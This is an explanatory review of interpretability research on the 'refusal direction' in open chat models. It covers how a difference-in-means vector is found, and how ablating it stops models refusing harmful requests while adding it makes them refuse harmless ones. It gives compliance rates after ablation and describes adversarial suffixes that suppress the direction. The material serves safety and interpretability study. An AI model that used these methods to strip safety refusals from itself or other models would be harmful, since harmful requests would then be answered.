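# The Refusal Direction in Chat Models of Different Sizes and Families

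## What a refusal direction is, and two explanations for why it recurs

A chat model is a language model that answers questions and follows instructions in conversation. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon, and the models typically do so with an apology and a sentence or two of explanation. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that one direction in a model's internal activations controls refusal in each of thirteen openly available chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (the numbers set by training). Removing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

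The refusal direction may recur at every size because small and large models refuse by the same mechanism. If so, researchers might be able to study safety-relevant behaviour in a small, cheap model and expect the result to hold in a large one. But the developers of these models probably also trained them to refuse in similar ways, and the direction may recur simply because of that similar training, which would make the finding less significant.

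### From text prediction to refusal

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which continues documents. If someone types a question into one, it may produce an answer or more questions, because some documents are lists of questions.

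Post-training is all the training after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the assistant's side of example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. Preference optimisation often comes next. It raises the probability of replies that human or automated judges prefer and lowers that of replies they reject. The result is the chat model. Post-training adjusts the parameters that pretraining set, so it can build a new mechanism or adapt an existing one. Much of the debate about refusal is over which of the two happened.

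### Directions in the residual stream

Modern chat models are mostly transformers, and a transformer is a stack of layers. Every token enters the stack as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens; the other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's vector separately. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer ℓ as a sum:

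h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector, and the other terms are what the layers have added so far. The formula leaves out some rescaling between layers. Since each layer adds to the total, an experimenter can add a vector too, and later layers will process the altered total like any other.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) uses the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model as a case study. This model has 16 layers and represents each token as a vector of 2,048 numbers. Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, these 2,048 numbers mark a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Lengths and angles work in this space as they do on paper, although nobody can picture it. Researchers call the numbers activations and the space activation space.

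A direction in that space can represent a concept. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses furriness as its example. If a layer's activation vector extends far along the furriness direction (that is, has a large projection onto it), the model is representing its input at that point as strongly furry. Text about a cat will tend to have large projections onto both furriness and pointy ears, so one vector carries many concepts at once. As Barez and colleagues explain, nothing in the residual stream gives any single number a special role. A concept's direction may lie at any angle to the axes, so someone looking there for one "refusal number" would probably not find it.

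The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions. The strong form covers all concepts, and the weak form covers only some. Barez and colleagues list evidence for the weak form and a fair number of counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat the hypothesis as an approximation that is useful in some settings, so researchers could not assume in advance that refusal would have a direction.

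### Finding a direction and testing it

To find a candidate, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position, and subtract the averages:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This is the difference-in-means. Labunets records the vector at the position from which the model predicts the first token of its reply, after it has read the whole request. The vector for any one request also reflects its topic, length and phrasing. Averaging over many requests removes most of that from the difference, but only if these features do not differ systematically between the two sets. If the harmful requests were all longer, r would partly be a direction for length. The subtraction also returns exactly one vector whatever the model contains, so the existence of r is not a finding in itself. r becomes interesting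 when changing the activations along it changes what the model does.

There are two ways to make that change. Activation addition adds the vector:

x′ = x + r

Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation vector x lies along r:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

In this formula, r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and r̂ᵀx is the projection of x onto r̂, computed by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products.

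A two-dimensional example shows how ablation and addition work. Suppose the average vector is (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). If a request has x = (5, 5), its projection onto r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), the part of x at right angles to r, whose projection onto r̂ is zero. Adding r to the harmless average (1, −1) gives (4, 3), the harmful average.

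Ablating the two averages moves both (4, 3) and (1, −1) to the same point, (1.12, −0.84). This removes the difference between them but hardly moves the harmless average. Ablation can therefore, in principle, remove a behaviour without wrecking the model's other behaviour, and in a real model it removes only one dimension out of thousands. Addition is cruder because it pushes every vector by the same amount. A request already at (4, 3) ends up at (7, 7), perhaps farther out than any natural input would go.

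Intervening on r tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal and whether it is sufficient to cause it. The projection onto r separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but this correlation does not establish either claim. The direction might be a by-product of reading about something dangerous, with no later layer using it.

Ablation tests whether the component along r is necessary for refusal. If the model still refuses after the component is removed, it did not need it. If the model stops refusing, its refusals depended on the component, provided that the model otherwise still works, since a model that outputs nonsense does not refuse either. Arditi and colleagues ablate at every layer and every token position so that a later layer cannot write the component back. Addition tests sufficiency by adding r, at the layer it came from, while the model processes a harmless request,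 and checking whether the model refuses. Adding r is sufficient only in a modest sense, because the rest of the model must still be able to turn r into a refusal.

A direction can pass both tests without being the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. Barez and colleagues make this point about directions that successfully steer a model towards or away from refusal. The tests also don't establish what the direction means. It could represent "this request is harmful", "I am about to decline", or some blend of these, and Arditi and colleagues leave the question open.

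### Persistence or recipe

The refusal direction recurs in the sense that the same procedure, applied afresh to each model, yields a vector with the same two effects. The vectors themselves can't be matched entry by entry when one has 2,048 numbers and another has 8,192, and even models of equal width generally organize their activation spaces differently if they were trained separately. An explanation therefore has to account for the shared function, but the mechanisms that produce it may differ between models.

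The persistence explanation is that models of different sizes come to rely on the same mechanism. They learn from overlapping text in which the difference between harmful and harmless requests is a real feature, and tracking that difference should help them predict the text. A bigger model would then sharpen the mechanism without replacing it. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues is a general version of this idea. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality, whatever their training objectives. *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026), a preprint, infers that refusal is a mixture of concepts that models share, not an artefact of each one, and that diverse training pipelines converge on it. It does not claim that every future model will fit the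 pattern.

Similarity between models is unreliable evidence for this, though. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with a baseline of randomly initialised ones, which have learned nothing. On a standard measure of how alike two sets of activations are, the random models scored 0.864 and the trained models 0.612. Some of the resemblance between networks evidently comes from their architecture. A random network cannot refuse anything, so the result does not bear directly on the refusal experiments, but it weakens any argument that uses internal similarity to show that models have found the same truth about the world.

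On the recipe explanation, the direction recurs because developers taught the models to refuse in similar ways. Refusals in training data tend to open with the same few words. If nearly every harmful request has a target reply that begins "I'm sorry", then training pushes the activations for all those requests towards producing the same first token, and so in roughly the same direction, which researchers later find. Labunets argues for this explicitly and supports it with measurements, in a single small model, of how training on refusals moves the activations. The recipe explanation accounts for why refusing requests about everything from fraud to explosives involves so few dimensions, which the persistence explanation leaves largely unexplained. It also implies that the direction might change or split up if developers taught refusal differently.

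The two explanations are compatible. Pretraining might supply a concept of harm, which post-training then connects to refusal. Arditi and colleagues suggest something similar, that the representation already exists in the base model and safety fine-tuning repurposes it. *Base LLMs refuse too* goes further and reports that some base models already decline some harmful requests. In two of the three models it examines, fine-tuning seems to strengthen an existing refusal mechanism. If the combined explanation is right, the concept of harm and its connection to refusal could change in different ways as models grow. A large model might keep a clear representation of harm while the connection to refusal depends entirely on how its developers trained it.

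The explanations come apart in what they lead one to expect from four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Persistence | Recipe | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Much of the refusal mechanism is present before post-training | No working refusal direction before post-training | A representation of harm is present, with a weak link to refusal or none |
| Changed training | Different ways of teaching refusal arrive at a similar mechanism | Different refusal data give a different geometry, perhaps with several directions | Harm stays put while its link to refusal changes |
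| Transfer between models | A direction translated from one model works in another, even if their training differed | Transfer depends on how similar the refusal training was | Harm transfers more reliably than refusal |
| Growing size | One mechanism keeps controlling refusal | The direction lasts as long as the recipe does | Harm remains represented, and control of refusal varies with training |

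The results from the thirteen models bear only on the bottom row, which is the least useful for distinguishing the two explanations. As long as developers keep using similar refusal data, both persistence and recipe predict that a bigger model will have a working direction. Changing the training is a much better test because the two explanations then predict different results.

Base models would be just as informative if they were trained only on human writing. But internet text since late 2022 includes ChatGPT's replies, some of them refusals, and *Base LLMs refuse too* raises the possibility that such text has leaked into the pretraining data of recent base models. A base model that refuses may therefore have already learned part of what chat training teaches, so finding a refusal direction in it would not show that the mechanism arises from ordinary human writing.

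*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) takes the refusal vector from a model after supervised fine-tuning and uses it to steer versions of that model that have had further training. If the old vector stops working, the further training may have only rotated the refusal direction, in which case a newly estimated vector would still work, or it may have made refusal impossible to steer along any direction. Only the second case would mean that refusal no longer depends on a single direction, and testing the old vector alone cannot distinguish the two.

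## The 2024 study of thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues first looked for a refusal circuit, meaning the particular attention heads and neurons that produce a refusal, according to their April 2024 preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They found a rough outline of one but learned little from it. So they guessed that many different harmful requests all produce one intermediate feature, which puts the model into a refusing mode. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals and injecting it should cause them.

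Earlier work had already made it plausible that adding a direction could cause refusals. As the post acknowledges, Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that adding a "harmfulness" direction to Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, raised its refusal rate on harmless requests by 8 percentage points. Stopping refusals was harder. When Rimsky and colleagues steered a model against refusal in 2023, its multiple-choice answers changed, but it still refused when writing freely.

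The thirteen models come from five families: Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34 billion), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama-3 (8 and 70 billion). The largest has forty times as many parameters as the smallest. Developers probably kept training fairly constant across sizes within a family, so the sample is good for testing whether size matters. It is much less useful for studying the effect of training, even though the families differ in their broad type of post-training.

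### How the study picks one vector

For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed differences in means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then used another 32 of each to choose among the results. The harmful requests come from public collections that researchers use to test safety training, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

Each combination of layer and token position has its own difference-in-means vector, so the researchers had to choose one. They considered only the positions after the user's request, where the chat format inserts a few fixed tokens to mark the start of the assistant's turn. Those tokens are the same for every request, so any difference between the activations there must come from the request, through attention. A model with 80 layers and five such tokens has 400 candidate vectors.

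To score a candidate, the researchers look at the model's prediction for the first token of its reply. Refusals usually open in one of a few ways, such as with the "I" of "I cannot", so the total probability of those opening tokens, p, is a cheap stand-in for the chance of a refusal. The score is the log-odds of p:

score = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 0 means that a refusal opening is as likely as all other openings combined. A score of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of refusal, or a probability of 95%, and a score of −3 means a probability of 5%. Log-odds are useful here because they still separate candidates when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 differ by less than 0.01, but their log-odds differ by 4.6.

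Each candidate gets two of these scores. Its bypass score is the average over the 32 harmful validation requests while the researchers ablate the vector, so a low score is a success. Its induce score is the average over the 32 harmless ones while they add the vector, and here a high score is a success. They pick the candidate with the lowest bypass score among those that pass three filters:

- The induce score must be above 0, so that adding the vector makes a refusal opening more likely than not.
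- Ablating the vector must hardly change the model's predictions on harmless requests. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they move apart, and the limit is 0.1.
- The vector must come from the first 80% of the layers.

The layer rule excludes directions close to the output because they might represent little more than the token "I". Ablating such a direction would then stop the model from writing "I", regardless of why it was refusing. The researchers wanted a direction from an earlier layer that represented something more abstract.

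Arditi and colleagues searched for a vector that works, and they describe the result as an existence proof. It shows that each of these models contains at least one direction with both effects. The search may not have found the best one, and a difference-in-means vector from an arbitrary layer may not have the same effects. *Refusal Structure Across Models*, an independent write-up of experiments on seven small chat models, shows how much the layer matters. In Llama-3.1 8B, ablating the vector from layer 9 gave an average compliance score of 0.795 on harmful requests, compared with 0.335 for the vector from layer 10 and 0.100 for the one from layer 8.

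With hundreds of candidates and only 32 validation requests of each kind, the winner could have scored well by chance. The main tests use requests that played no part in the search, so a lucky validation score would not carry over to them.

### The two main tests

The ablation test uses 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which covers ten categories, including fraud, malware, harassment and privacy. Each reply gets two scores. The refusal score records whether the reply contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI assistant". The safety score records whether the reply is harmless, as judged by Llama Guard 2, a classifier that Meta trained for this purpose. Gibberish would lower the refusal score but not the safety score, so a fall in both means that the model is answering the requests.

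Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals in all thirteen models and also lowered their safety scores.

The addition test uses 100 harmless requests from Alpaca. With the vector added, the models refused requests they would normally have answered. The preview post gives some odd examples from Gemma 7B. The model refused to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that machine learning can serve malicious purposes. It responded to a question about why gamification matters in education with a warning that gamification can be addictive and that education is not a game.

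These replies are fluent and give reasons that fit the request, so the vector does more than make the model apologize. But the replies don't show whether the vector represents harm or refusal, because a model that had only started to refuse could generate a reason afterwards.

The filter on induce scores slightly weakens the addition test, because the search discards any vector that fails to induce refusal on the validation set. In the preview post, the researchers chose each direction only for its effect when ablated, and it still induced refusals when they added it. This is better evidence that both effects belong to the same direction, because the selection procedure didn't guarantee the second one.

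The paper also examines refusals that fail without any direct change to the activations. Adding certain strings of text, called adversarial suffixes, to the end of a harmful request can get a model to answer it. Arditi and colleagues found that one such suffix suppressed the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B, and the model stopped refusing. This matters because ablation and addition can push a model into states that ordinary text would never produce, whereas here text alone weakened the direction. The researchers acknowledge that they analyzed only one model and one suffix.

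### What varies between the models

The paper also lists the vector that the search chose for each model and its scores, which are much less uniform than the headline result. Qwen 72B and Llama-3 70B both have 80 layers, but the chosen vector comes from layer 62 in Qwen and layer 25 in Llama-3. Layer 62 is nearly as late as possible, since the 80% rule cuts the search off at layer 64.

This may mean that the two models refuse by different mechanisms, but the chosen layer is a poor indicator of where a model computes whether to refuse. The residual stream carries a vector forward until later layers change it, so many layers can contain much the same direction, and a small difference in validation score may determine which layer is chosen. In Llama-3.1 8B, for instance, *Refusal Structure Across Models* finds that the refusal vectors from about layer 15 onwards are nearly parallel, although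 ablating the vectors from layers 9 to 11 has more effect. We can conclude only that the chosen layers don't support the idea that the mechanism stays at the same relative depth.

The difference in induce scores is harder to explain away. Llama-3 8B scores 7.681 and Llama-3 70B scores 0.126. For a request with exactly the average score, adding the vector makes the odds in favour of a refusal opening about 2,200 to 1 in the 8B model, but only about 1.13 to 1, a probability of 53%, in the 70B model. The two models belong to the same family and generation, so their post-training was presumably similar, but the 70B model only just passed the filter.

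I would expect anyone who wants to extrapolate from small models to large ones to worry about this pair of numbers.

Llama-3 70B may still contain a vector that induces refusal far better, because the search selects for the lowest bypass score and could have missed it. The added vector also keeps the length of the difference in means, and a longer one might have worked.

Later measurements suggest that the weak result holds in more than one model. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) reran the original selection procedure on chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They compared it with their own method, which picks a direction by its effect on the model's internal activations, without using the output tokens. Ablation worked well in the two largest models, Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, but addition induced fewer refusals in them than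 in smaller models. On Gemma-2 27B, the original procedure failed to select a direction. Siu and colleagues note that this model's activations for harmful and harmless requests are unusually similar, which may make a good direction very hard to extract.

They also object to judging refusal by its opening tokens. "I can do that!" starts with the same token as "I cannot", and a reply that begins "Here's why I cannot help" is a refusal whose first word doesn't signal one. A low induce score might therefore mean that a model refuses in words the score doesn't count. This objection applies less to the main tests, which look for whole phrases and, for harmful requests, also use Llama Guard.

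### Refusals that survive ablation

The clearest evidence against a strong reading of the paper's title is in the paper itself. It comes from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests with a classifier that checks whether the reply does what the request asks for. The researchers ran it on permanently edited copies of the models, an edit equivalent to ablating the direction on every run. They did so with and without each model's default system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of the conversation to tell the model how to behave. These are the rates of harmful compliance for Llama-2:

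| Model | With the default system prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |

The default prompt for Llama-2 includes an instruction to avoid harmful and unethical content. With that instruction in place, ablation mostly failed. After ablation, the Qwen models complied with about 80% of the requests with or without their system prompt.

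So the direction is necessary for most of the refusals that Llama-2 produces without a system prompt, but apparently not for many of those it produces when the prompt tells it to be careful. There are two possible explanations, and the compliance rates are not enough to decide between them. The model may have a second route to refusal, in which it follows a written instruction to decline as it would follow an instruction to answer in French, without relying on the direction that safety training uses. Or the prompt may change which direction matters, in which case a vector estimated with the prompt in place would work better.

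Model size may matter here too. With the prompt, the 7B model complies at 28% of its rate without the prompt, the 13B at 11%, and the 70B at 7%. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, so a second route to refusal that depends on following instructions should get stronger with size. A study that tested only bare requests would miss such a difference between small and large models. However, these are only three models from one family, and a failure to comply isn't always a refusal, because confused or useless answers also count as failures.

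### Whether the models still work

Arditi and colleagues tested whether ablation affects a model's other abilities by comparing the edited models with the originals on standard benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). Scores on these three barely changed, and nearly all the differences were within the margin of error. The exceptions were Qwen 7B and Yi 34B.

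However, accuracy dropped in every model on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people into repeating common falsehoods. The researchers point out that its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics that models refuse. That explanation seems reasonable, but it means that the direction also affects behavior other than outright refusal. Declining to endorse a conspiracy theory may draw on the same feature as declining to help with a crime. The KL filter was unlikely to catch this because its harmless requests are everyday instructions.

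*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports a more targeted check using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing the refusal direction left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged, but it lowered the probability of a refusal when the model had to answer the same sort of question in its own words. So a model's ability to answer and its tendency to refuse appear to be fairly separate, at least for questions like these. The paper also confirms on Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B that removing the direction lowers refusal and adding it raises refusal.

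### The limits that the researchers state

Arditi and colleagues say that their findings may not hold for models they did not test, especially larger ones, including the leading proprietary models and future models. The test requires access to a model's activations, so outsiders cannot run it on proprietary models. The researchers also say that their method of extracting the direction relies on several heuristics and is probably not the best available.

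The preview post is more specific about why the pattern might break, noting that future open models will be larger and that developers may fine-tune them by different methods. These are separate risks, and the thirteen successes are better evidence about size than about fine-tuning. If a new 500-billion-parameter model had no refusal direction, either its size or its training could be the cause.

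The researchers also leave open what the direction represents, which limits what its recurrence can show even among the thirteen models. If the vector represents danger in one model and declining a request in another, both models would pass the two tests without sharing a meaningful mechanism.

### Replications on small models

The basic result is easy to reproduce on a small model. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, ran the procedure on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a single 8 GB graphics card, and fixed the criteria for success before running any model. Ablating the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 16% to 84%. A second run with newly sampled requests picked the same layer and gave similar numbers.

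Leung also repeated both tests with a random direction of the same length, to check whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Ablating the random direction left refusals at 100%, and adding it left refusals of harmless requests at 9%. This is a good control for addition, where the vector's length determines the size of the disturbance, but it is weaker for ablation. In a space of more than a thousand dimensions, an activation vector usually has almost no component along a random direction, so removing that component barely disturbs the model. A stricter control would ablate an unrelated direction along which the activations are large.

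Leung first tried Gemma 3 1B, which refused only about 40% of the harmful requests to begin with. That was below the minimum he had set in advance, so he recorded the model as untestable and drew no conclusion about whether it has a refusal direction.

The seven models in *Refusal Structure Across Models* give a more mixed picture. The figures are the highest compliance with harmful requests that ablating any one vector achieved:

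| Model | Peak compliance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | about 96% |
| Qwen 1.8B | about 90% |
| Gemma 2B | about 90% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | about 80% |
| Phi-3-mini | about 39% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | about 21% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | about 15% |

Two of these models, Qwen 1.8B and Gemma 2B, were in the 2024 study, and both give the expected results, but the two Llama-3.2 models do not. According to the write-up, the Llama models spread refusal over several directions, possibly because of training choices or scale. Size alone can't explain the difference, since Qwen3 1.7B is smaller than Llama-3.2 3B and has the cleanest result.

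The Llama-3.2 results may instead reflect the choice of token position. These experiments took every vector from the last token position, whereas Arditi and colleagues searched several positions and selected an earlier one for both of their Llama-3 models. A wider search might also find a better vector in the Llama-3.2 models, so they are only probable exceptions until someone runs it. Replications are more consistent for adding the direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the difference-in-means direction induced refusal in every model tested.

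*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) extends the experiment to refusals in which a model declines to answer a factual question because it doesn't know the answer. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, pushing the activations along one direction could make every reply open like a refusal. But in Qwen3, only about a third of those replies continued as refusals, and the rest answered the question. When Kazei left the activations alone and forced the model to begin with the refusal opening, about a third of the replies were again refusals.

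In that model, the direction seems to control little more than how the reply begins. Refusing for lack of knowledge may work differently from refusing on grounds of harm, so the result doesn't apply directly to the 2024 study. But it does show that a model can have a high log-odds score for the first token and still rarely refuse, which is a good reason to treat the induce scores with caution and give more weight to tests that evaluate the whole reply.

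## Several refusal directions inside one model

The selection procedure of Arditi and colleagues returns one vector per model, so it could not have found a second. To find more directions, some later researchers have searched for other vectors that control the refusal of harmful requests, and others have computed a separate vector for each kind of refusal.

### Searching by gradient

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* describes a search that doesn't rely on averages. It treats the vector r as a list of adjustable numbers, starts with random ones, and improves them by gradient descent, the same step-by-step method that trains the models. The model's own parameters stay fixed. At each step, the algorithm adds up three penalties:

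- The ablation penalty is high if the model is still unlikely to answer a harmful request when r is ablated.
- The addition penalty is high if the model is still unlikely to refuse a harmless request when r is added.
- The retain penalty is the KL divergence between the model's outputs on harmless requests with and without ablation.

The algorithm then changes r slightly to lower the total. The researchers ran it on seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Ablating the optimised vectors stopped refusals about as well as ablating the difference-in-means vectors, and did less damage elsewhere. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the TruthfulQA score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 with the difference-in-means vector but only to 56.7 with the optimised one. Part of the TruthfulQA loss in the 2024 study therefore probably came from the choice of vector,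 not from the loss of refusal itself.

### Concept cones

The researchers then looked for whole regions of working vectors. They searched for N vectors b₁, …, b_N, all at right angles to one another, such that every mixture of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below 0 and at least one above 0

controls refusal. The set of these mixtures is a concept cone. With two vectors it is the quarter of a plane that lies between two perpendicular arrows. Negative coefficients are excluded because subtracting a refusal direction should make refusal less likely, so such mixtures could cancel out.

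To test each cone, the researchers drew 256 vectors from it at random and ablated them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model, although the worst vectors in a cone became less effective as its dimension rose. Effectiveness declined less in larger Qwen2.5 models, while in Gemma 2 2B it dropped sharply beyond four dimensions.

A narrow cone would be unremarkable, because tilting a working vector slightly should hardly change its effect. These cones are wide, since their edges are perpendicular and each edge must also control refusal. But even a wide cone could arise from a single underlying direction. Suppose that refusal depended only on the direction (1, 1) in a plane. The perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are each at 45 degrees to it. Adding either vector to an activation increases its component along (1, 1), and ablating either one from an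 activation that lies along (1, 1) halves that component. Both vectors would therefore partly control refusal, even though it depended only on (1, 1).

This explanation is less convincing for five dimensions. If five perpendicular vectors were all equally close to one underlying direction, ablating any one of them would remove only a fifth of the component along that direction, which seems too little to stop most refusals. Some evidence also suggests that vectors in a cone have different effects. When the researchers tried a few vectors from Gemma 2 2B's cone on each request and kept the most effective, they got more compliance than when they randomly sampled the same number of replies using one optimised vector. The advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew.

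### Why orthogonal directions can still interact

A more direct check is to look for a refusal direction r at right angles to the difference-in-means vector v. The search found such directions. Ablating v then leaves the component along r unchanged:

if rᵀv = 0, then rᵀ(x − v̂v̂ᵀx) = rᵀx

The equation holds only at the point where the experimenter changes the vector. The next layer computes its update from the changed vector, and that computation is non-linear. For example, a layer might add something along r whenever the component along v is large. Because v and r are orthogonal, ablating v doesn't directly change the component along r. But that layer no longer adds to it, so the component along r ends up smaller.

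The researchers observed this kind of interaction when they tracked the cosine similarity between the activations and each direction through the layers on 128 harmful requests. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Ablating either direction lowered the activations' similarity to the other in later layers.

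They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer ℓ under consideration,

cos(x_ℓ, λ) = cos(x_ℓ with μ ablated, λ)

cos(x_ℓ, μ) = cos(x_ℓ with λ ablated, μ)

Ablating one direction throughout the model must not change how strongly the activations express the other. The search enforces this with a fourth penalty, so the directions it finds are only approximately independent. They could still interact through a third direction that the two cosines don't measure.

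With this penalty in place, the researchers found several directions that were independent of the difference-in-means vector and of one another. Each stopped refusals far more often than a random vector did, although the later ones in the sequence were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, compliance rose steadily as they ablated more of these directions together, and with four it exceeded the level reached by ablating the difference-in-means vector. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar gain, presumably because those vectors largely duplicate one another.

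A search this flexible might find vectors that have an effect when manipulated but that the model never uses on ordinary text. To check, the researchers trained adversarial suffixes to suppress the first independent direction. The suffixes suppressed it, so text can evidently affect this direction. With the suffixes, the model complied with 36% of the harmful requests, about as often as when the researchers ablated the direction. But the training also rewarded suffixes for making the model's response open compliantly, so the 36% may not be due to the direction alone.

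The search is also biased toward finding other ways to produce the same outputs as the difference-in-means vector, because its target replies came from models with that vector ablated or added. The researchers acknowledge that this may hide more distinct mechanisms.

### Refusals for different reasons

All these directions concern harmful requests, but chat models also decline for other reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed difference-in-means vectors for eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Some categories concern harm or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Others cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person.

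In Gemma, the vectors for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Those for hate speech and help with crimes were nearly parallel, at 0.92, while those for the main safety category and incomplete requests were nearly orthogonal, at 0.13. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because vectors from fresh samples of the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.95. Topic might explain some of them, since a request for an audio transcript differs from a request for a racist joke in much more than the reason for declining.

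Joad and colleagues then added each vector while the model processed 200 requests, half of which it should refuse. For nearly every vector, increasing the strength made the model refuse more of the requests it should refuse and more of those it should answer (over-refusal), until it refused almost everything. All the vectors necessarily look alike at that point, so results at weaker settings are more informative. In Gemma, the vector for help with crimes produced 98% refusal and 66% over-refusal at strength 30. The vector for requests that treat the model as a person needed twice that strength to produce 100% and 66%. These two vectors have a similarity of only 0.41 but give almost the same trade-off. One exception is Qwen's vector for incomplete requests, which hardly changed the refusal rate even at full strength.

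The choice of vector affected the wording more. When the researchers asked how to steal money from an old lady and added the vector for incomplete requests, Gemma replied that it didn't understand the question. With the vector for unqualified advice, it replied that stealing is illegal and that it was not a lawyer. The wording of Llama's refusals matched the vector less closely.

Ablation separated the categories more clearly. The researchers removed one safety direction and measured how many requests the models still refused:

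| Category | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Help with crimes | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Treating the model as a person | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| No determinate answer | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Incomplete request | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 remained in most non-safety categories. The figures for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because the test used requests that Gemma had refused, and those models may have answered some of them anyway. Llama also kept refusing 43% of requests in a second general safety category, so the boundary isn't always between safety and non-safety categories.

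A failed ablation may also just mean that the vector was a poor estimate. On a test pool covering all the categories, a vector from one sample of a safety dataset reversed only 2% of Gemma's refusals, while a vector from a curated sample of the same dataset reversed 76%. Still, the most effective vector for Gemma, computed from requests in all eleven categories, reversed 97% of refusals in the harm and policy categories but only 41% in the other four. This is better evidence that refusals in those four categories also depend on something else. It may not be much like a safety mechanism, because a model that receives an incomplete question can do little except ask for the rest.

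### Shared and specific features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why different vectors act so similarly when added. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which here had 16,384 entries for each Gemma layer. These directions, called features, are often easier to interpret than the raw activations. For each category, the researchers ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on answered ones. Adding the average direction of the top ten features produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, while random features had a much weaker effect.

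The categories share many of these features. At layer 20 of Gemma, any two categories have between 767 and 977 of their top 1,000 features in common. Lists this long may exaggerate the overlap, because only a small part of the dictionary is active at any one token and many of the 1,000 features may barely distinguish the two sets of requests. Other features, such as one for requests to transcribe audio, belong to only one or a few categories.

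On this account, each refusal vector is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to its category. Suppose v₁ = s + t₁ and v₂ = s + t₂, where s, t₁ and t₂ are perpendicular and equally long. The cosine similarity between v₁ and v₂ is then 0.5, in the middle of the typical range, and adding either vector moves the activations the same distance along s. If s determines whether the model refuses and t₁ and t₂ determine how it words the refusal, this would explain why the refusal rates are similar but the wordings differ.

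It is less clear what the shared features represent. GPT-4 labelled them based on the requests that activated them most, and it labelled one feature "Commissioned public-harm communications" in the combined data but "Unsupported modality request" in another dataset.

### Ignorance and safety

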